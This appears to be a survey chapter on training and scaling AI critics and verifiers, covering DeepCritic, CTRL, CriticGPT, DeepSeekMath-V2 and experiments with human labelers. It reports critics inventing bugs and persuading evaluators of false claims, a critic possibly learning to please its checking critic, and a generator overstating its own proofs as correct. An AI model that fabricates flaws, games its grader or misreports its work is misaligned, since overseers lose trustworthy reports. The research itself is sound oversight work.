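*DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic based on Qwen2.5-7B to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. In the first stage, the critic learned to imitate about 4,500 long critiques written by the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. The large model critiqued each step, then wrote a second critique that either checked the step by another method or looked for mistakes in the first critique. The researchers kept a solution only if the second verdict on every step matched the human label. For about 14% of the wrong steps in the solutions they kept, the first critique had approved the step and the second corrected that verdict.

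In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the critic for correctly naming the first wrong step, or for recognising that there was none. One version used 40,700 examples with human labels. Another used 14,200 examples with automatic labels. To produce these, a model completed each solution many times from each step. A step was labelled as the first wrong one if no completion from it reached the right answer but most completions from earlier steps did.

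The score in the table is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, where it must identify the first wrong step. The average covers six test sets, including the two shown.

| Critic | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 42.9 | 36.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 72.2 | 52.4 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B | 23.8 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
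| Llama-3.1 | 70B | 72.5 | 47.6 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4o | not published | 72.1 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek reasoning version of Qwen | 7B | 71.9 | 69.9 | 63.4 |
| DeepCritic, first stage only | 7B | 59.2 | 61.2 | 54.1 |
| DeepCritic, automatic labels | 7B | 70.7 | 65.9 | 63.5 |
| DeepCritic, human labels | 7B | 74.0 | 72.9 | 67.1 |

Enlarging Qwen2.5 from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised the average by 20.5 points. Training the 7-billion-parameter model raised it by 20.0 points after the first stage and 33.0 after both. By the formula used for CriticGPT, with parameters in place of compute, the full training would be equivalent to about a 40-fold increase in size. The equivalent increase would be 12-fold on GSM8K alone and 210-fold on MATH, a set of competition problems. These factors differ for the same trained critic mainly because enlarging the model helped much more on GSM8K than on MATH.

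The 7B critic learned to write critiques from a 72B teacher, so it reached this score with a larger model's help. It scored about the same as the teacher after the first stage of training and overtook it only through reinforcement learning. General reasoning training can also account for much of the gain, because the DeepSeek model scored 63.4 without being trained specifically as a critic.

### What different training signals leave unrewarded

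DeepCritic and CriticGPT learned from different training signals, and other critics have learned from still others. In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate human critiques. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained CTRL, a 32-billion-parameter code critic, by rewarding it when a generator used its critique to write a program that passed every test.

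| Training signal | Used by | What earns credit | What can go uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | Wang and colleagues | Resembling a critique that a person wrote | False claims in a convincing style |
| Human preferences | McAleese and colleagues | A high rating from contractors | Flaws that the contractors don't notice |
| Known answers | Yang and colleagues | Naming the first wrong step | A bad explanation of a real error |
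| Success of the revision | Xie and colleagues | A revised program that passes the tests | A wrong verdict, or a critique that just supplies a solution |

Shepherd shows the weakness of training a critic by imitation. Its roughly 8,000 training examples came mostly from Stack Exchange and Reddit replies, filtered by users' votes, with 1,317 from paid annotators. Human evaluators preferred its critiques to ChatGPT's 49.6% of the time, essentially a tie. It wrote more top-rated critiques than ChatGPT but also gave more wrong verdicts. Its explanations could also be false when the verdict was right. One answer claimed that some frogs also eat fruit and vegetables, while the reference answer was that frogs eat insects. Shepherd correctly called the answer inaccurate, but then claimed that some frogs live mainly on plants.

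The two stages of CTRL's training improved different abilities. In the first, the critic learned from critiques written with access to the test results. This raised its verdict score from 61.2 to 68.6 but barely improved the revisions. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the generator alone solved 7.9%. Revising with critiques from either the untrained or the first-stage critic raised this to 8.4%. With the first-stage critic, the generator fixed 3.5% of programs and broke 3.0%. After the second stage, reinforcement learning, the generator fixed 4.7% and broke 0.9%, for a pass rate of 11.8%, while the critic's verdict score rose only to 69.1. Critiques from GPT-4o, a leading general model, gave a pass rate of 10.7%, lower than the trained 32B critic's.

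A successful revision doesn't prove that the critique was right, because the generator may fix a program despite a vague critique. The critic may also solve the problem itself, as on *RealCritic*. The DeepSeek reasoning model often did this when Yang and colleagues used it as a critic. Programs revised with CTRL's critiques resembled the originals less than those revised after self-critique (0.31 versus 0.48 on a similarity scale). Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that CTRL recommends major changes when they are needed, but a critic that proposed its own solutions would have the same effect.

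Rewarding a critic only for the revised answer can also make its verdicts worse. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Critique-RL* with a 3-billion-parameter critic for mathematics. When they rewarded it for every correct final answer, it became too cautious and left many errors uncorrected. When they gave a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.2 for preserving a right one, it became too aggressive and led to right answers being changed to wrong ones. In each case, it got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

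The researchers trained the critic in two stages. The first rewarded correct verdicts, and the second rewarded successful revisions while still giving some credit for verdicts. On MATH, the trained critic's verdicts were correct 82.8% of the time. When the researchers removed the second stage's safeguards for verdicts, this fell to 77.7%.

### Do larger models gain more from training?

Xi and colleagues trained critics with 3 and 7 billion parameters by the same method, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives the share of correct verdicts after imitation and after reinforcement learning. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

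| Test | Parameters | After imitation (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | Gain in points | Wrong verdicts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 66.5 | 82.8 | 16 | 49% |
| MATH | 7B | 67.6 | 85.2 | 18 | 54% |
| GSM8K | 3B | 76.3 | 87.4 | 11 | 47% |
| GSM8K | 7B | 79.4 | 90.4 | 11 | 53% |
| AQuA | 3B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 8 | 21% |
| AQuA | 7B | 68.7 | 78.1 | 9 | 30% |

The gain in points was about the same at both sizes. The generator's accuracy after revision also rose by similar amounts, an average of 7.1 points with the 3B critic and 7.3 with the 7B critic. But the larger critic gained more on every test when the gain is measured as the share of wrong verdicts removed.

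The evidence is limited because the two critics are close in size and each judged answers from a generator of its own size, so the 7B critic may have faced harder errors. The table is also useless for estimating a compute multiple for the same reason. After imitation, the 7B critic beat the 3B one by only 1.1 points on MATH, so under the CriticGPT formula the reinforcement learning would be equivalent to a more than 300,000-fold increase in size.

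Other results suggest that training and size together improve critique. CriticGPT beat ChatGPT across a range of sizes. In the planning experiment by Akyürek and colleagues, larger critics did better only after reinforcement learning. But larger critics can also be better without special training. *CriticSearch* (2025) used critics to reward the individual steps of a search agent, and a 30-billion-parameter critic agreed with human judgments more than smaller ones did, although it also came from a newer generation of models.

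Training might help larger models more partly because reinforcement learning needs some successes to strengthen. Xie and colleagues sampled a group of critiques for each program and strengthened those that led to better revisions than the group's average. If every critique in a group fails, the critic learns nothing from that group. If each group has eight critiques, a critic that succeeds 10% of the time will have at least one success in 57% of groups, but a critic that succeeds 1% of the time will have one in only 8%.

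Before training CTRL, Xie and colleagues tested untrained critics of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that could see the test results. The 7B critic never improved a generator's pass rate, while the 32B critic raised a 32B generator's pass rate by half, so they trained only a 32B critic. However, the reported changes are all multiples of a ninth, a tenth or an eleventh, which suggests that each generator had solved only about ten problems before revision.

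The strongest model has no larger teacher, so its developer needs another source of critiques. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B on its own critiques, a method called SCRIT. The model could see a correct solution to the same problem while it wrote each training critique. It then checked its own corrected solution, and the researchers discarded critiques whose corrections failed. After training, the model could critique without a reference solution.

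A 72B model can still gain from critique training. On solutions that were all wrong, the share that the model corrected rose from 39.7% to 50.0%. On its own solutions, accuracy after critique rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. The method also produced less training data for hard problems, because about 92% of critiques passed the check on GSM8K problems but only 27% did on olympiad problems.

Critics trained with SCRIT did better the larger they were, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, so size still mattered after training. This result doesn't show whether the larger critics gained more from training, because they would also have started from a higher level.

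Training a critic can also improve accuracy more than training the generator. Xi and colleagues started with a 7B generator that solved 45.7% of MATH problems. Training it directly with reinforcement learning raised this to 49.8%, or 52.4% with a vote among three answers. Adding a trained critic to the unchanged generator gave 58.4%, with a similar number of outputs per problem. But a generator trained to correct itself reached 56.5%, so most of the advantage didn't require a separate critic.

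### New subjects and new generators

A critic trained on one model's answers can help improve another model's answers. DeepCritic's 7B critic raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B on 500 MATH problems from 77.0% to 82.0%, while the same 7B model without critique training lowered it to 76.2%. Xi and colleagues tried a similar pairing, and their 7B critic added only 1.2 points.

CTRL was trained only on programs written by a Qwen model. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when GPT-4o wrote the programs instead.

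| Test | No critique | Untrained 32B critic | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 20.6 | 20.2 | 23.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.3 | 35.4 | 33.4 |
| MBPP+ | 77.7 | 76.7 | 77.8 |

CTRL did better than the untrained critic on two of the three tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, training made the critic less useful to GPT-4o, although the trained critic had helped the Qwen generator on the same problems.

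Critique training also transfers unevenly to new subjects. SCRIT trained on mathematics, but it raised the share of wrong answers corrected on MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, from 27.4% to 50.7%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score rose when all the answers were wrong but fell slightly, from 31.1% to 29.5%, when half were right.

To test CriticGPT beyond code, OpenAI had it review ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Contractors who reviewed flawless-rated answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. This comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.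 The result also doesn't show that training on code improved CriticGPT's critiques of other answers, since an untrained ChatGPT critic might have found many of the same problems.

Xi and colleagues compared trained 7B critics on a new subject, using answers by Qwen2.5-72B to TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions on mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. Only 21.4% of the answers were right. The critic trained by imitation gave correct verdicts 23.0% of the time, about the same as if it had accepted every answer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems doubled this to 46.6%, but rejecting every answer would have scored 78.6%. If the critic trained by reinforcement learning accepted every correct answer, it caught about a third of the wrong ones.

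## Critics that reason at length and use more test-time compute

A developer can also improve a critic by using more computation on each answer the critic reviews. The critic can reason for longer before giving its verdict, or write several independent critiques and take the majority verdict. A program can search for a good critique by using a reward model to choose among partial drafts. How much these methods help depends on how the developer trained the critic, so the effects of training and test-time compute are hard to separate.

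### Reasoning before the verdict

Many verifiers read an answer and return only a score. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) instead trained models to write out a check of each step and then say whether the solution is correct. In one problem, Netflix costs $10 a month, while Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each with 20% off the pair. The proposed solution mistakenly applied the discount to a single $10 and charged $8 for both. A verifier that only gave scores assigned this solution a 99.9% chance of being correct. The reasoning verifier calculated that the pair costs $16 and assigned the solution a 0.15% chance.

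Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters on GSM8K and tested them on the harder MATH problems. Larger verifiers did better, and at each size the verifier that reasoned beat the one that only gave scores.

Critics that reason for longer are not always more accurate. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, asked general reasoning models to check mathematical solutions step by step. When a 14-billion-parameter model got the verdict right, its reasoning was usually under 3,000 tokens long. Wrong verdicts came at all lengths, with a spike at 7,000 to 8,000 tokens. The models sometimes repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens, and sometimes tried to solve the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. Length may not have caused all these failures, since hard problems probably lead to both longer reasoning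 and more mistakes.

A little training fixed much of this. Khalifa and colleagues collected 1,000 written checks that agreed with human labels on every step and stayed under a length limit. Fine-tuning on these checks improved all four models they tried, which ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The smallest model's F1 rose by more than 70 points, though part of that gain probably came from learning to give a readable verdict at all. After training, the 14-billion-parameter critic outperformed the 32-billion-parameter one. Training also made extra tokens more useful. At the same token budget, the trained critic beat the untrained one by 7.2% on part of the test.

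Useful reasoning can be quite short. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to pick the better of two answers. The reward depended only on the verdict. The models learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck the answers under review. Their reasoning settled at around 500 tokens.

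Whitehouse and colleagues compared these critics with versions of the same Llama models trained for general reasoning on 800,000 long examples generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They tested both on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. A critic got credit for a pair only if it chose the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

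| Model | General reasoning training (%) | Trained to judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 30.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama, 70B | 46.0 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 68.9 | not tested |

Training to judge added 11.5 points at the smaller size and 14 at the larger, but neither critic matched DeepSeek-R1. In the DeepCritic experiment on mathematics, general reasoning training came much closer to matching critique training. The difference in subject may explain this, since many JudgeBench questions require knowledge that reasoning can't supply.

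### When a vote helps

Suppose that each of a critic's verdicts is right 70% of the time. If it gives three independent verdicts on an answer, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three verdicts are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote raises accuracy to 78.4%, and with enough such verdicts it would approach 100%. But if the three verdicts are always right or wrong together, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

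Real critics probably fall in between. Suppose that 20% of answers contain something that misleads the critic every time, and that its verdicts on the rest are independent and right 87.5% of the time. A single verdict is again right 70% of the time overall. A majority of three is right 76.6% of the time, and adding more votes cannot raise accuracy above 80%. Voting lowers accuracy on answers that the critic usually misjudges. If each verdict is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time.

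A critic's verdict can depend on the order in which it reads two answers. On JudgeBench, Whitehouse and colleagues found that the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama chose the better answer 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other. Taking many verdicts in the same order would repeat this bias. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) shuffled the answers before each critique so that the bias would partly cancel out.

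Liu and colleagues' critic, DeepSeek-GRM, has 27 billion parameters. For each question, it writes its own criteria, then a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for every answer. They combine several critiques by adding up the scores. Using eight critiques instead of one random critique raised the critic's average score on four benchmarks by 2.7 points. They also tested a critic that writes a critique but produces its score through a separate numerical output. Using eight critiques improved this critic by only 0.3 points, because its scores hardly varied even when the critiques did.

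A vote counts bad critiques as much as good ones, so Liu and colleagues trained another model to predict which critiques had led to the right scores. With 32 critiques, a plain vote scored 71.0. Discarding the half that this model rated lowest before voting raised the score to 72.8. Using only the top-rated critique scored 71.5, so filtering worked better combined with voting than as a replacement for it.

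### Thirty-two critiques or a larger model

The table compares one critique with 32. The single critiques come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. The two critics' scores come from different tests, so they are not comparable with each other.

| Critic | Parameters | One critique | Vote among 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 8B | 59.8 | 61.3 |
| J1 | 70B | 69.6 | 70.4 |
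| DeepSeek-GRM | 27B | 69.9 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with filter | 27B | 69.9 | 72.8 |

Liu and colleagues report larger gains, 3.1 points without the filter and 4.9 with it, because they compare the vote with a single random critique, which scored 67.9. A developer who could use only one critique would choose greedy decoding, so the smaller gains in the table are more useful.

For J1, size mattered far more than voting. The computation needed to write a critique is roughly proportional to the model's parameters and the critique's length. Voting over 32 critiques from the 8B model therefore takes nearly four times as much computation as writing one critique of the same length with the 70B model, yet it scored 8.3 points lower. The larger critic also started from a later Llama release, so size may not account for the whole difference. Voting helped the 8B critic more on some subjects than on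 others. It raised accuracy from 70.0% to 76.6% on pairs of answers to MATH problems, but only from 54.0% to 54.9% on pairs that tested instruction-following.

Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion. On Reward Bench, a test that covers chat, safety and reasoning, a vote among 32 critiques raised DeepSeek-GRM's score from 86.0% to 88.5%, about the same as that of a critic with 671 billion parameters and similar training. With the filter, eight critiques were enough to beat the larger critic.

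The vote looks good here partly because a model 25 times as large was only about 2.5 points better. Matching the larger model this way does not save computation, since 32 critiques from a 27B model take as much as one from a model with 32 × 27 = 864 billion parameters. The 671B model is also a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its single critique would take even less computation. The small critic does need less memory and is easier to train. Eight filtered critiques use computation more efficiently, although the filter is itself a 27B model that has to read every critique.

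The two papers also report different results for long reasoning. When Liu and colleagues tried DeepSeek-R1 on 300 Reward Bench questions, it did worse than a 236B critic without reasoning training, and they concluded that long reasoning does little for general judging. Whitehouse and colleagues reported a score of 90.6% for the same model on the full benchmark, higher than DeepSeek-GRM's score with unfiltered voting. The small sample could explain a few points of the difference. The judging method may also have contributed, since Whitehouse and colleagues asked directly which of two answers was better, while DeepSeek-GRM's method scores each answer.

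### Searching for a more complete critique

Voting can combine verdicts and scores, but not written critiques. For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues used Force Sampling Beam Search, which makes the model start quoting the answer so that it has to find something to criticise.

1. The model writes four critiques, each of which must begin by quoting a passage.
2. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best two.
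3. The model extends each of these in four ways, and each extension must quote another passage.
4. The program again keeps the best two, and continues until there have been four rounds of writing.

This produces 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques for each answer. The program then picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + bonus × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique has a reward score of 2.0 and criticises two passages, while another has a score of 1.4 and criticises five. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the shorter critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. A developer can therefore change how thorough the critic is by adjusting the bonus, without retraining it.

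Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also contain more invented bugs and nitpicks. For example, a critic might be right about its most obvious complaint 80% of the time but about its fifth only 30%, so including the fifth would usually add a false or trivial problem. McAleese and colleagues also found that models that invented bugs more often tended to catch more of the known ones, so a high catch rate alone can be a sign of indiscriminate criticism.

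"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" tested four sizes of bonus for quoting more passages, which gave critiques with an average of two to five quotes, and usually used the setting that gave four. On bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, a larger bonus made critiques more complete but less accurate. The search also made critiques from ChatGPT more complete. But without CriticGPT's training, ChatGPT was not as accurate at any setting as CriticGPT was at its most accurate.

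McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting is best for training other models. They considered it too expensive to collect human ratings and train a new model for each setting. Writing more drafts can't make up for flaws that contractors tend to overlook, because the reward model learned from the contractors' ratings.

### Checking whether a reported flaw is real

A critic that learns only from its verdicts can earn full reward for a false critique. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, faced this problem when they trained a critic to grade mathematical proofs without seeing a reference solution. Experts had graded each training proof 0 (seriously flawed), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 1 (complete and rigorous). If s is the expert's grade and s′ the critic's, the reward was

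1 − |s′ − s|

A critic that gave a flawed proof the right grade would get the full reward of 1, even if it had invented the flaw.

Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the critiques as well, and trained a second critic on these grades to check whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the proof's grade. They then multiplied the first critic's reward by the second critic's rating, so inventing a flaw could reduce the reward to zero. The average rating of the first critic's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its grades for proofs stayed equally accurate. A benchmark that scored only those grades would have shown no progress. But the second critic supplied both the ratings and part of the reward, so the first critic may partly have learned to write critiques that this critic rates highly.

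Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to replace human graders. For each new proof, the critic wrote many critiques, and the second critic checked every reported flaw several times. If enough critiques with the lowest grade survived a majority vote, the proof received that grade. If no reported flaw survived, the proof counted as correct. Unclear cases went to an expert or were discarded. This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks they agreed well with experts' judgments. If the critic missed a proof's flaws in every critique, the proof would still enter the training data labeled as correct.

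The finished model both wrote and critiqued proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 critiques in total. It then rewrote the best proofs in response to critiques, prioritising critiques that reported a flaw. It repeated this process for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 critiques.

Such a strict rule is powerful if the checks are independent. If each check has only a 5% chance of catching a particular flaw, the flawed proof passes all 64 checks 0.95⁶⁴ = 4% of the time. But false alarms accumulate in the same way. If each check wrongly rejects a sound proof 1% of the time, that proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time. Running this many checks therefore requires a critic that rarely rejects sound proofs.

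According to expert graders, the model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it could usually identify the real flaws in its own proof. In those cases it was better at critiquing proofs than at generating them, although there were few such cases.

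The generator needed specific training to assess its own proofs accurately. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate critic could easily find flaws. They then based 24% of the generator's reward on whether its self-assessment was honest and accurate, and the other 76% on the quality of the proof.

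### Another check or another answer

Tokens spent on checking are not available for writing more answers. If a model writes N answers and V verdicts on each, the total cost is

cost = N × (cost of an answer + V × cost of a verdict)

The best way to split compute between generating answers and critiquing them depends on how much compute is available. Suppose a generator is right 30% of the time, and a critic accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each verdict takes as much compute as an answer, and if an answer gets three verdicts, the majority decides. The program picks an accepted answer at random, or any answer if the critic rejects them all.

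| Budget (answers plus verdicts) | How it is spent | Accuracy, independent verdicts | Accuracy, identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 answers, 1 verdict each | 55% | 55% |
| 8 | 2 answers, 3 verdicts each | 47% | 43% |
| 32 | 16 answers, 1 verdict each | 63% | 63% |
| 32 | 8 answers, 3 verdicts each | 76% | 62% |

With the small budget, it is better to generate more answers, because two answers are often both wrong. With the large budget, at least one answer is nearly always correct, so it is better to check the answers more carefully. Careful checking loses this advantage if repeated verdicts on the same answer are always identical.

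Comparisons that count only solutions can leave out the compute used to check them. On MATH, Zhang and colleagues' reasoning verifier reached the same accuracy with about five solutions as a score-only verifier did with 32, a 6.4-fold reduction. But at their usual 32 written checks per solution, those five solutions would need 160 checks. If a check is as long as a solution, the reasoning verifier uses about five times as much text in total. Fewer checks may be enough in some cases, since a single written check per solution already did better than the score-only verifier on college mathematics.

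On tasks where many answers can be compared directly, checking also has to beat a majority vote among the answers, which needs no extra computation. Such votes are harder to use for computer programs, because two correct programs can look very different. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, the 2026 study of competitive programming mentioned earlier, therefore relied on a 36-billion-parameter model's judgments of its own programs. When the model wrote eight programs per problem and judged each once, the chosen program was correct about 43% of the time. Judging each program eight times raised this to 48%. Choosing a correct program whenever there was one would have given 54%.

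After verification training, a verdict took about 10,000 tokens and a program about 60,000, so seven more verdicts would use more tokens than another program. The researchers concluded that the main limit was the model's ability to recognise correct programs, not the number of verdicts. One would expect this if the model's verdicts shared many errors.

The model gained more from its critiques when it used them to revise a program than when it chose among several. In one set-up, it wrote a program, then criticised and revised it for up to 16 rounds. In another, it wrote separate programs and chose among them. At about 160,000 tokens per problem, revising reached 49% accuracy and choosing reached 45%. Unlike a verdict, which can only help to rank programs, a critique may also show how to repair one.

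Revision stopped helping at about 500,000 tokens, when accuracy had reached 55%. Running 16 chains of revision in parallel raised accuracy to 61% but took 7.6 million tokens per problem, about 15 times as many.

### Verification training as preparation for generation

The same study found that practice at judging programs made the model better at writing them. Before training it to solve problems, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train it on about 160,000 programs from earlier training runs. The model analysed each program and predicted whether it would pass the tests, and its reward depended only on the prediction.

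At the start of training, the model accepted about 96% of correct programs, and this barely changed. The share of accepted programs that were correct rose from about 78% to 89%. Together with a final accuracy of about 89%, these figures imply that the model's error detection rate rose from roughly 40% to just over 70%. Like the weak critics on *Hard2Verify*, the model initially accepted too many wrong answers, and training mostly corrected this.

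The researchers then trained this model to write programs and compared it with one that had skipped the verification stage.

| Stage | Without verification training | With verification training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on writing programs | 20% | 26% |
| After training on writing programs | 33% | 38% |

The final two models each used roughly 70,000 tokens per problem, so the gain did not come from longer answers. The paper's explanation is that the model had become better at evaluating its own work while reasoning.

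Verification training alone did not let the model solve many new problems. With 256 attempts at each problem, both models in the table's first row solved between 57% and 59% of the problems. The model trained on verification was more likely to succeed on any one attempt, as one would expect if it had learned to notice and avoid its usual mistakes. Only training on writing programs let it solve many more problems, about 73% of them.

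The gain may have other explanations. The model read thousands of correct programs during verification training and could have learned programming techniques from them. The comparison also controls for the tokens used per answer but not for training compute, which the verification stage increased. However, more training on writing programs might not have closed the gap, because the model without verification training had stopped improving.

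Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2024. Adding written checks to a model's training data improved the solutions it wrote. Adding correct solutions made it better at verification, though adding too many made it worse. The checks improved solutions more on word puzzles, where a program had written them without errors, than on GSM8K, where a model had written them and some were probably wrong.

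These results make it hard to measure critique and generation as separate abilities, since training one can improve both. A reasoning model's generation score also partly measures critique, because it reflects any corrections the model made before answering.

Which model generates better programs can depend on how much checking the test allows. The competitive programming paper also trained a version of its model on writing, checking and revising together. When writing a single program, this version was right 34% of the time, four points less than the model that had learned to verify and to write in separate stages. With 16 parallel chains of 16 rounds each, it was slightly ahead, at 61% to 60%.

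## Stronger critics in the hands of human evaluators

A critic that scores well on a benchmark may not help the people who read its critiques. They usually have no answer key, so they may dismiss a true critique or accept a false one.

Suppose half the answers in a set are flawed, and a person rejects an answer only when the critic persuades them to. With a weak critic, they might reject 50% of the flawed answers and 10% of the sound ones, and be right 70% of the time. A stronger critic might find more flaws but also argue more convincingly when it is wrong. If the person then rejected 65% of the flawed answers and 30% of the sound ones, their accuracy would fall to 67.5%, even though a benchmark that counted only the real flaws found would show an improvement.

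### Eight critiques beside each summary

In the 2022 assistance experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to write as many critiques of a summary as they could. There were three kinds of summary: one written by the best model, one written honestly by a person, and one written by the same person with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Labelers reviewed each kind with or without help, which made six conditions. Six labelers worked on each question, one per condition, and none had seen the passage before.

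Labelers who received help saw up to eight critiques, all by the best model, with the ones it rated most helpful at the top. They could copy a critique with one click and edit it. The researchers chose longer passages than those in training because they expected help to matter more on longer texts.

With critiques to help them, labelers criticised more of the model's summaries (78%, compared with 54% without help) and gave them a lower average rating (4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6). These figures alone don't show that labelers became more accurate, because accepting false or petty critiques would have the same effect.

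The deliberately misleading summaries provide a better test because their writers knew what was wrong with them. The writers checked whether labelers had found the planted flaw and judged whether each of the labelers' critiques was valid. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it.

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
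| Share of labelers' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The increase in planted flaws found is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But labelers with help still missed the planted flaw more than half the time. They also wrote about 70% more invalid critiques, though the share of their critiques that were valid barely changed.

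Every summary in this test was flawed, so the result doesn't show how often the critic would persuade labelers to reject a sound summary.

### Did labelers look less hard?

Labelers with help copied most of their critiques from the model and edited only 15.3% of the copies. They copied about as many critiques as unaided labelers wrote. Since the total rose by about half, labelers with help must have written roughly half as many critiques of their own as unaided labelers did. The model may already have made the points they would have made, or they may have searched less carefully. Their instructions were to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

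The extra critiques were mostly minor and mostly about missing information, although labelers also found more major and critical flaws. Help had little effect on how long labelers took.

In an earlier trial, the researchers varied how many model critiques labelers saw. Labelers found an average of 0.74 critiques per summary without help, 1.06 when they saw four model critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight, so the second four helped almost as much as the first four. This trial didn't vary the strength of the critic, and in the main experiment only the best model gave help, so neither shows whether a larger critic would help people more than a smaller one.

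Another early trial did compare critiques from different sources. Labelers chose the better of two answers, and a choice counted as correct if it matched the combined view of five unaided people. Critiques written by people made labelers significantly more accurate, while any gain from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. Since people also wrote helpful critiques more often than the model did, this result suggests that better critiques help more. However, a critique that correctly exposed a flaw all five people had missed would have counted against a labeler who believed it.

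### People working with CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues tested whether CriticGPT, OpenAI's trained code critic, helped people on a harder task. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python reviewed code written by ChatGPT. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. In the assisted condition, CriticGPT's critique was already in the answer box when they started. Contractors often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

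Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows preference rates for code with naturally occurring bugs, counting a tie as half a win.

| Comparison | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a person alone | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT over a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% |

People working with CriticGPT wrote critiques that left out substantially fewer serious problems than those by people alone, but no fewer than CriticGPT's own. People mainly helped by removing false claims and nitpicks, which were less common in the teams' critiques than in CriticGPT's but more common than in those by people alone.

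The teams were also more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone at the same rate of false claims and nitpicks. This held at every setting of the model's trade-off between finding bugs and avoiding false claims.

McAleese and colleagues say that people working alone performed worse mainly because they made fewer comments. Some contractors also did not know particular Python libraries. A critic can help such contractors, but they will struggle to tell when the critic is wrong.

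### Real and invented security holes

Some critiques are easy to check. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opened only files inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around this check with a similarly named folder. A reader can confirm the flaw by trying "/safedir-old", which starts with the same characters but is a different folder.

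In another example, CriticGPT reviewed a person's encryption code. It warned that a library's name could clash with an older, insecure library's, and that the code ignored the tag showing whether a message has been altered. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one comment on this code was invented, but they don't say which. Both warnings refer to real features of the code and describe a plausible danger, so a reader who didn't know the library would have to look them up.

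Raters in the preference comparison saw a description of the known bug, which gave them some protection from convincing mistakes. An evaluator deciding whether new code works has no such description.

McAleese and colleagues tested that situation with competitive programming problems. Contractors saw two programs, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the working program and couldn't run the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their choices.

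The researchers suspect that the critic was too weak for such hard problems. They had to sample ChatGPT many times to get working solutions, but the critic wrote only one critique of each program. The critic was also an early version, roughly the size of GPT-4, and lacked the search procedure that OpenAI later added. A stronger critic might have helped, but the researchers did not test one.

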